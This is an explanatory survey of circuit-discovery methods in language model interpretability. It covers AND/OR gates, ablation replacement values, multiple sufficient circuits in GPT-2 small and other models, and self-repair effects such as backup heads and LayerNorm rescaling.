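Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to whole circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe a circuit as a set of gates, where each gate is a component that receives connections from others. They add a third type of gate to AND and OR, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute a separate amount.

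They build all three in a tiny transformer with two heads. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and x is the sum of the two outputs. The AND gate computes max(0, x − 1), and the OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The ADDER passes x on unchanged, and its second head outputs 1.5 instead of 1 when active.

| Active heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
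| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising either head of the ADDER lowers the output and denoising either one raises it, so both methods find both heads. This gives the first of the paper's two corollaries, that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

According to the second corollary, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness score contains every connection of each AND and ADDER gate but only one connection of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness score contains every connection of each OR and ADDER gate but only one of each AND gate. Completeness here means how badly the model does once the circuit is removed, which is a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues used. In causal terms, faithfulness requires a sufficient set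 and completeness requires a blocking set. For example, if the output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), the smallest faithful circuit has A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄, while the smallest complete one has A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂.

Most search methods use noising and look for small, faithful circuits, so they don't need to keep a second branch of an OR. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, tests connections one at a time. It replaces a connection's activity with the corrupted value and permanently removes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. Given A OR B, if ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still works. Removing B would then change the output, so ACDC keeps B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead.

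Some other methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while the rest stay in place, and these tend to miss both branches. Methods that learn a mask over all the connections keep one branch, and the mask's starting values determine which. In either case, the absence of a second branch from the published circuit is not evidence that the model lacks one.

Chen and colleagues propose to search in both directions at once. With x as the clean prompt and x̃ as the corrupted one, they look for the circuit that minimises

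D(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)) + D(M(x̃) ‖ C(x̃, x))

while staying under a size limit. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. M(x) stands for the full model's predictions on the clean prompt. C(x, x̃) stands for the predictions when the circuit's connections carry clean activity and all others carry corrupted activity, and C(x̃, x) reverses this. The left-hand term is small when the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The right-hand term is small when cleaning everything outside the circuit fails to bring the behaviour back, which means that the circuit contains a blocking set. An OR gate passes only if the circuit includes both branches.

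They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, predicting plausible end years for a war, and choosing pronouns that agree with their subjects. At equal size, removing a circuit found in both directions damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone. Circuits found in both directions also varied less between random seeds. On the indirect object task, with 1,000 connections and a learned mask, two circuits found by noising alone differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two found in both directions.

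The gates also behaved roughly as expected from their labels. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates mostly combined inputs from heads with the same function, as when several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name mover, while the AND gates mostly combined inputs with different functions.

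However, the combined circuits were only about as faithful as those from noising alone, except with the gradient method, which had been missing OR gates altogether. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. But their second corollary predicts this result. One branch of an OR is enough for full faithfulness, so adding the other can't raise the score. The result is therefore better evidence that faithfulness is a limited measure than that the added branches have little value.

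A more serious limitation is that the analysis assumes each gate feeds directly into the output. In the earlier model, H occurs given (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). Suppose all five components are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted one. Noising any one component still leaves a complete pathway, and denoising any one doesn't complete a pathway, so testing single components in both directions finds none of them.

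The combined objective does better because it scores whole sets. The set {A, B, D} satisfies both terms because A and B produce H, and C and E alone can't. But it omits C and E, and four other three-component sets satisfy the objective equally well. So a circuit can be both sufficient and blocking without being unique or including every component involved. *CLUE* (2025), which proposes a method for making models forget, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies models during further training, have since used the combined approach.

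### Causes that single tests miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that OR gates are a problem for every method that changes one component and watches the output. Such methods test whether the output would have been different without that component, and this test fails when another cause is enough to produce the same output.

In Mueller's example of overdetermination, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activity. Removing either one makes little difference while the other is active, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Preemption is easier to uncover, because removing the working component activates its backup. With overdetermination, no single removal shows which components to test together. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 10⁴³ subsets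 in all.

Mueller recommends both removing a component's activity when it is active and injecting activity when it is not. He also recommends more varied prompts, because a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may be interchangeable on questions about countries but not on other questions.

Missing a few components so that a search can finish is harder to justify if the misses are not random, and Mueller argues that they may not be. If models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, testing components one at a time will systematically hide the more redundant kinds. This is the worst pattern of error for safety, because the behaviours that are hardest to find would also be the hardest to remove.

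It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since ADDER gates contributed more to GPT-2 small's output than AND or OR gates did. But the researchers also found connections that made little difference when removed individually.

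Mueller also points out that if A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducked. The boulder did not cause him to survive, since he would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, if one patching experiment shows that head 1 affects head 2, and another shows that head 2 affects the output, head 1 may still not affect the output. Researchers have to test for that effect directly before claiming it.

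### No neutral replacement

In the truth tables, 0 meant that a signal was absent, but a real network has no equivalent setting. In the Colosseum example, the corrupted activity is the model's activity for the Louvre, so patching it in removes evidence for "Rome" and also adds evidence for "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt could lead to different conclusions.

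Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why an ablation can hurt a model's performance. In deletion, the model loses information that the component carried about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement value disrupts later components, either because it suggests a different prompt or because it creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the component was useful on this prompt.

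To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activity with whichever constant does the least damage across the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is fixed at a

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than a*, the best constant. This is true of any other constant by definition, and the damage from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore be spoofing. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, a* did 11.1% of the damage of zeroing, 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage of resampling, so most of the damage measured with these common methods was spoofing.

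### Twelve neurons that seem necessary

In Study 1 of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), zeroing and resampling led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options, such as A for Paris and B for Stockholm. Yavuz measured the answer margin (the logit difference between the two letters) and selected 12 neurons by how much the margin fell when they were set to zero.

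Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The results carried over to rephrased questions, and on ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons still cut the margin by 24%.

Yavuz then set the 12 neurons to their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter.

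The neurons' activity explains the difference. It had a typical size of 2.53, but on any one question it typically differed from its average on the others by only 0.12, about a twentieth as much. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head in a way that also works for neurons:

activity on a prompt = average activity + deviation on that prompt

Zeroing a neuron removes both its average activity and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling replaces it with the deviation from another prompt. If a neuron averages 2.5 and has an activity of 2.6 on the Paris question, zeroing changes it by 2.6 and mean ablation by only 0.1. If damage were proportional to the size of the change, a change a twentieth as large as the one from zeroing would cut the margin by about 1.4%. Deviations in opposite directions would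 partly cancel, reducing the cut further.

The model therefore relies on a steady signal from these neurons, but the signal is nearly the same whichever city is the right answer, so it can't be what makes the model choose Paris over another city. In Li and Janson's terms, the 27% is almost all spoofing. Even under zeroing, calling the group "necessary" overstates its role. In a pilot run, Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and none cut the margin by half, so the model still favoured the right letter.

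Random neurons were a poor control because comparing against them shows only that the selected neurons matter more than most. Using the same neurons with values from other questions was more informative, but exchanging values among capital questions can't reveal information that all capital questions share, such as their topic or the fact that the answer should be a letter.

A study of deception could run into this limit. If every test prompt contains a request to lie, a head that detects the request will have similar activity on all of them. Resampling within that set leaves the head's signal intact, so the head looks irrelevant. To find the head, researchers would have to take replacement values from prompts that contain requests for honest answers.

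Zeroing sometimes does about as much damage as its alternatives. In Yavuz's second study, which used questions that require two steps of reasoning, this was true of replacing one group of neurons' values with those from other questions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on a set of school maths problems by 40.6%, while replacing their outputs with averages (mean ablation) lowered them by 36.3%. Mean ablation would have preserved a constant signal from those heads, so losing such a signal is unlikely to explain the drop.

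### Keeping only the circuit

The replacement value can matter even more when researchers ablate everything except the circuit, because they then replace most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and selected components that contributed to each of its predictions. He then tested what happened when he removed those components and when he kept only those components.

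| Replacement value | Removing the components changes the prediction | Keeping only the components preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement values hardly affects the removal test, but it does affect the sufficiency test. Oskin explains that most of what the model writes at a given position works against the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes this opposition, which is part of why the circuit succeeds.

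Oskin also reports, from a separate search, that as few as eight components can produce a prediction when all others at that position are set to zero. This shows that those components are sufficient under zeroing, but the table gives good reason to doubt that they would be sufficient if the others were replaced with other values.

Which replacement to use depends on the claim. To show that a model needs a component for some behaviour, a researcher should use the replacement most likely to preserve that behaviour, such as Li and Janson's constant. Otherwise the behaviour might stop because the ablation disrupted the model. If the claim is that a circuit is enough by itself, the same constant makes the test easier to pass, because the researcher has tuned the rest of the network to help. Ideally, a sufficient circuit would pass with any reasonable replacement, and some newer methods try to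 certify this for a range of values at once.

The same replacement value can give different results depending on where researchers insert it. A transformer mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before adding them to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's output before this mixing with zeroing the corresponding numbers after the mixing, when they no longer belong to one head. On a copying task, the two methods' scores for the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five top-scoring heads did not overlap.

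Each test in the table below supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. It supports that narrower claim only for the prompts and replacement values used.

| Test and result | Claim it supports | Claim it is often mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Noising one component stops the behaviour | The behaviour depends on that component while the others have their clean activity | The component produces the behaviour, or no other route could |
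| Noising one component changes nothing | The behaviour does not depend on that component alone | The component plays no part |
| Denoising one component restores the behaviour | Its clean activity is enough, given what the prompts share and the work of earlier components | The component can produce the behaviour by itself, or the model needs it |
| Denoising one component changes nothing | Its clean activity is not enough without other changes | The component is irrelevant |
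| Zeroing a component lowers performance | The model relies on its output, which may be constant, or the zeros disrupt later components | The component carries information about this prompt |
| Values from other prompts change nothing | The behaviour does not depend on how the component's activity differs between those prompts | The component does nothing, or carries nothing that those prompts share |
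| Ablating everything outside a circuit preserves the behaviour | The circuit is a sufficient set | The circuit is the only mechanism, or the one that the intact model uses |
| Ablating a whole circuit stops the behaviour | The circuit contains a blocking set, or its removal disrupts the model more generally | The circuit contains every component that can contribute to the behaviour |

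## Can one behaviour have several sufficient circuits?

One behaviour can have many sufficient circuits. Researchers have found them in both toy networks and language models, though they could test every possibility only in the toy networks. They disagree about whether two circuits for the same task are separate mechanisms inside the model or incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism.

Three terms help to state the disagreement. A subgraph is a set of components and connections, such as the circuit a search method returns. A mechanism is a causal process that runs in the model. Two mechanisms for a behaviour are separate if each keeps working after researchers disable the other. An algorithm is the rule a mechanism follows, stated without mentioning particular neurons. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary model, C₁ and C₂ are two subgraphs and two mechanisms, but they are identical copies,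 so they follow the same algorithm.

A researcher can find several subgraphs by searching several times. To show that a model has several mechanisms, the researcher needs interventions that disable one mechanism and leave another working. To show that it has several algorithms, the researcher needs inputs or interventions on which those algorithms would give different results.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

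Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to test every circuit. They trained one to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 18 connections. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

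They then looked for the algorithm in each circuit by treating neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if 0.5 counts as "on" and an AND gate if it counts as "off". A reading of the whole circuit is acceptable if its gates fit together and produce XOR. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 acceptable readings each, or 45,543 in total.

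They also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "(P or Q) and not (P and Q)" and "(P and not Q) or (Q and not P)". They took two formulas and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so by this test one network implements two different algorithms.

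When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for formulas from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. The counts fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had fewer spare parts.

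There is less variety than these totals suggest, though. The 85 circuits may include some that are just a smaller perfect circuit plus idle connections. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Many of the 45,543 readings are different labels for the same activity, as with the neuron that could be OR or AND. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also only three neurons wide.

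*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines which small networks have many equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers produced more of them, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to whether a circuit was unique. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway that contained more and more redundant circuits, so in those networks, at least, finding many circuits did not indicate many mechanisms.

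### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 10,000 digits and nobody can test them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues instead searched repeatedly, penalising each new search for reusing what earlier ones had found.

1. Give each connection e an adjustable number l(e). A function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the more strongly the search favours keeping that connection.
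2. Adjust these numbers until the search settles on a small circuit, R, that performs the task and whose removal stops the model from performing it.
3. Start again with an extra penalty for favouring any connection in R.

With E as the set of all connections, the penalty is

L(overlap) = (1 / |E|) × the sum of σ(l(e)) over every e in R

and the second search minimises

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁ L(sparsity) + λ₂ L(completeness) + λ₃ L(overlap)

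where the λs set how much each aim counts.

On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, including grammar tests and completing the documentation of Python code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

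Chen and colleagues report that pairs of circuits shared far more components than connections. This is unsurprising, since a circuit of a thousand connections can involve most of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Someone who described A and B only by listing their heads might think they were nearly the same circuit.

The overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. With a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of its connections under the easier requirement and 34% under the harder one. Part of the variety therefore comes from using an easier requirement, because more circuits can rank one name above another than can reproduce everything the model predicts.

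The order in which a method tests connections can also change the circuit it finds. ACDC tests connections one at a time and normally goes through the heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and kept everything else the same, only 174 of the 608 connections selected in at least one run were selected in every run.

### A theorem about crowding

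Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting such pairs. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the model's scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Divide the possible totals into bins of width δ. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin, and their scores then differ by at most δ. For circuits of s connections chosen from E, this must happen when

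C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where C(E, s) is the number of such circuits, B is the largest effect of any one connection, and D is the number of scores to match across all the prompts. If the bins are crowded enough, some pair in the same bin must also have little overlap.

The argument is weaker than the experiments. It shows that two circuits agree with each other, but both could be wrong. The theorem assumes, without proving, that the circuits also stay close to the full model. It also assumes that effects add up, which is doubtful when a circuit leaves out 96% of the network. The counting works only for small sets of prompts. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small. Even if no connection could change a score by more than δ, and each prompt had only one score, the bins would outnumber the circuits once there were more than about 21 prompts.

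### The three-edge core

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for the indirect object task. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Random selection would almost never produce even one connection common to all 20, and the searches kept these 11 despite a penalty for overlap. The researchers nevertheless take the small overlap as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core.

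The 11 connections by themselves were over 90% accurate. By testing every smaller combination, Chen and colleagues found three that were 86.7% accurate on their own. These three edges, as connections are called in graph theory, form a chain:

input → first MLP → head 7 in layer 10 → output

(Layers and heads are numbered from zero.) The head receives information about what to copy, but none about where to look.

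This circuit probably doesn't solve the task the way the full model does. Wang and colleagues had identified the same head as one of the few that make the right answer less likely, because it lowers the scores of names it attends to. Without information about where to attend, it would attend to all the words equally. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit just favours the name that occurs less often. It is sufficient on most of the test prompts, but its algorithm differs from the one Wang and colleagues described.

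Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the core from the otherwise intact model.

| Core connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The single removals show that none of the three connections is necessary in the full model. The double removals are harder to interpret. A model that had only lost the information about which name was right would be guessing between two names, and should score about 50%. This one scored 31%, so it picked the wrong name more than two thirds of the time. Setting the connections to zero must therefore have done something besides removing a cause, such as disturbing later components or leaving other components with nothing to counteract them.

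The result is stranger because the core is a chain. Removing any one link breaks the chain, and the model still answers almost perfectly, so it doesn't need the chain. Any effect of removing a second link must therefore come through other routes. For example, after researchers cut the head's connection to the output, cutting its input from the first MLP can only affect what the head passes to the last few components. Surprisingly, this second cut lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Someone should repeat the test with other replacement values before treating the core as a cause that the model needs.

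### Is nothing indispensable?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no indispensable components for this task. Their results support this for single edges, but not for the three-edge core as a whole. When they deleted all three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they searched again with those edges forbidden, they found no good circuit for the task as usually defined, as none exceeded 80% accuracy.

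They found alternatives only after splitting the task in two. The right name comes first in half of the prompts, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and second in the other half ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). For each half on its own, the search returned accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of all connections and none of the three edges.

But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. In the first half, a circuit can always choose the first name, and in the second half it can always choose the second. Neither rule requires detecting which name occurs twice, and each would fail on half of the original prompts. Good circuits for the halves therefore don't show that a circuit for the whole task can leave out the core.

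The three-edge core may contain a blocking set even though none of its edges is necessary, like A and D in the model with components A to E. The evidence is incomplete, because failing to find a circuit doesn't prove that none exists, and the 31% result may partly reflect disruption.

### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

The circuits above came from searches through thousands of connections. Yavuz instead chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, so he could not miss an alternative within that group. His second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. He copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question, to see whether the model would then rank Simba above Scar.

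Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer to the intermediate step in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped it. A few neurons were often enough, and the smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons.

Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common and could each flip the answer. He found such pairs for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Each subset was minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it could flip the answer.

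These subsets are sufficient in a narrower sense than a circuit is. Giving them activity from another question changes the answer while the rest of the model keeps running, but they don't produce the answer by themselves. Yavuz also judged the flips by the model's scores and, for the non-overlapping subsets, did not check what text the model would write. Activity from an unrelated question also substantially lowered the right answer's score, so some of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

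Separate subsets also don't require separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, like the inputs of an ADDER gate. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and many pairs of these five-neuron sets have no neuron in common. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the size of the lead determines whether there are separate sufficient subsets.

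The results fit this explanation. Where the model's lead was below 4, 13 of 15 questions had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data. But a smaller lead should make more subsets sufficient to change the answer, whether or not the model has more mechanisms.

### Seventy-five circuits and one computation

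Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different while carrying out the same computation. They used a copying task in which the model is given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The rule is always the same, but the researchers varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control set with a natural mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

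In the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of the connections that appeared in either. Two searches within the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself and not from word frequency. A researcher who compared only the structures could mistake this difference for evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

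To test what the differing connections did, the researchers then started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and by 73 points on the others. Random connections added 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

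Two other results support the same conclusion. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those common to all five lacked. When Makou and colleagues copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, the model gave the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

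These results would mean little if the tests always found circuits interchangeable, so the researchers built a case in which they knew the mechanisms were different. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. Six of these showed the selective damage expected from separate mechanisms. Removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not use of the table, and removing the MLPs after the first layer did the reverse.

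Makou and colleagues ran the same search and comparison on those six models.

| Measure | Same rule, different word frequencies | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same condition | 39% to 80% | 79% |
| Overlap between circuits for different conditions | 37% to 76% | 21% |
| Benefit of condition-specific connections on other conditions, relative to their own | 81% to 97% | −6% |

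The comparison can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models that researchers built to have them. Mechanisms in a large language model might be less cleanly divided. The method also treats a connection as the same at every position in the prompt, so it could miss two mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons for finding different circuits for one behaviour: the search is unstable, one computation contains several sufficient subgraphs, or the model has independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two and is compatible with the third, but doesn't establish it. They say that only targeted removal of several circuits would establish it.

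The same caution applies to circuits A and B in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as alternatives that are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But removing A from the full model cut accuracy to 46.2%, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections were still in place. B is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, but it did not maintain accuracy in the full model after A was removed. Nobody has yet shown that the two subgraphs are separate mechanisms.

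### Twenty connections that a behaviour depends on

Some behaviours do seem to depend on a small set of connections. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models distinguish people from things. A person, such as an engineer, is likely to follow "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing, such as a storm, is more likely to follow "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

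The study covered GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The sufficient circuits were large. In GPT-2 small, it took 1,342 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. Yet patching only the 20 highest-ranked connections with activity from the other sentence in each pair reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056 in all four models. Patching other groups of 20 did much less damage, and the most damaging of those tested still left faithfulness at 0.58.

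This does not necessarily contradict the idea that nothing is indispensable, because the experiments tested different things. Chen and colleagues showed that removing any one of three connections had almost no effect, whereas Punzo and colleagues removed 20 connections together. The two studies also used different tasks and replacement values.

The result also doesn't show that each model has only one mechanism for the behaviour. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-scoring, so it was almost certainly one of the 20. The two sentences in a pair differ only in their verb, and patching this connection gives the first MLP "flooded" in place of "inspected". If later components all depend on the first MLP for information about the verb, they will fail together, whether they form one mechanism or several.

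Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup circuit after removing the 20 connections. The best one had a faithfulness of 0.056. The search adds little to the first result, because the entire remaining network did about as badly. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread across many connections.

Their circuits were unusually stable, overlapping by 80% to 100% across searches with three different samples of sentences. But the method ranks connections by their estimated importance and, unlike the penalised search in GPT-2 small, does not favour alternatives, so it can return the same circuit every time and still miss others that would work.

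The circuit also depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour. When they replaced nouns such as "engineer" with the names of people and things, a new search found circuits that overlapped with the originals by about 40% to 70%. When they changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the original GPT-2 circuit was right 5% of the time, while the full model was right 86%. They conclude that they found a circuit for this kind of sentence, not the circuit for animacy.

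### Does uniqueness matter?

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a system, even if other explanations would do so equally well. They give the example of a dispute about a patching method. Critics said the method could activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use, and so misdescribe how the model works. Defenders replied that people could still use its explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

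The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree everywhere that matters. The two versions of mechanics agree on every experiment, but rival circuits have usually been compared on only one set of prompts. The three-edge circuit predicts GPT-2 small's answer on most indirect object prompts. If it works by counting names, it should fail when both names occur twice, and the full model might not. Two circuits can both score 100% on the same test and still disagree on other prompts, and a researcher who has found only one of them won't see that disagreement.

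Knowing one sufficient circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, however many others exist. But preventing the behaviour requires a blocking set, which knowing one sufficient circuit doesn't provide.

Preventing a behaviour doesn't require a unique explanation of it. In the animacy study, removing 20 connections stopped the behaviour on the test sentences, although nobody knows how many mechanisms or algorithms are involved. Two researchers could disagree about the algorithm and still choose the same connections to remove. But prevention does require blocking every pathway that could produce the behaviour in use, including pathways that the test prompts never activated. Researchers could miss such a pathway even if they agreed on a single circuit.

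Uniqueness matters most when the aim is to understand how the model reached an answer. "It counted the names" and "it found the repeated name and copied the other one" are incompatible accounts of a single run, even if both predict "Mary". Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would settle such cases, since a rival account is not false just because it needs one more neuron. They suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network and give a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out. By that standard, a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero is an incomplete explanation, because the test doesn't show what the rest of the network was doing.

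## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of its circuit?

Removing a circuit changes the input to every later component, and the resulting changes in their outputs often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Despite the name, a component can do this without detecting any damage, by applying its usual computation to the changed input. Only some kinds of self-repair mean that the model has a second way to produce the behaviour.

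### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and rescaling

Wang and colleagues found an early case in 2022, the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

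To measure self-repair, researchers need to know how much a head's removal would cost if nothing else changed. They use its direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single heads on ordinary text and found it in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

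Some of this self-repair comes from a rescaling step, LayerNorm. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number n, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, n′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in the logit = (n/n′ − 1) × original logit + (n/n′) × change in direct effect

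Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and n is 2% larger than n′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

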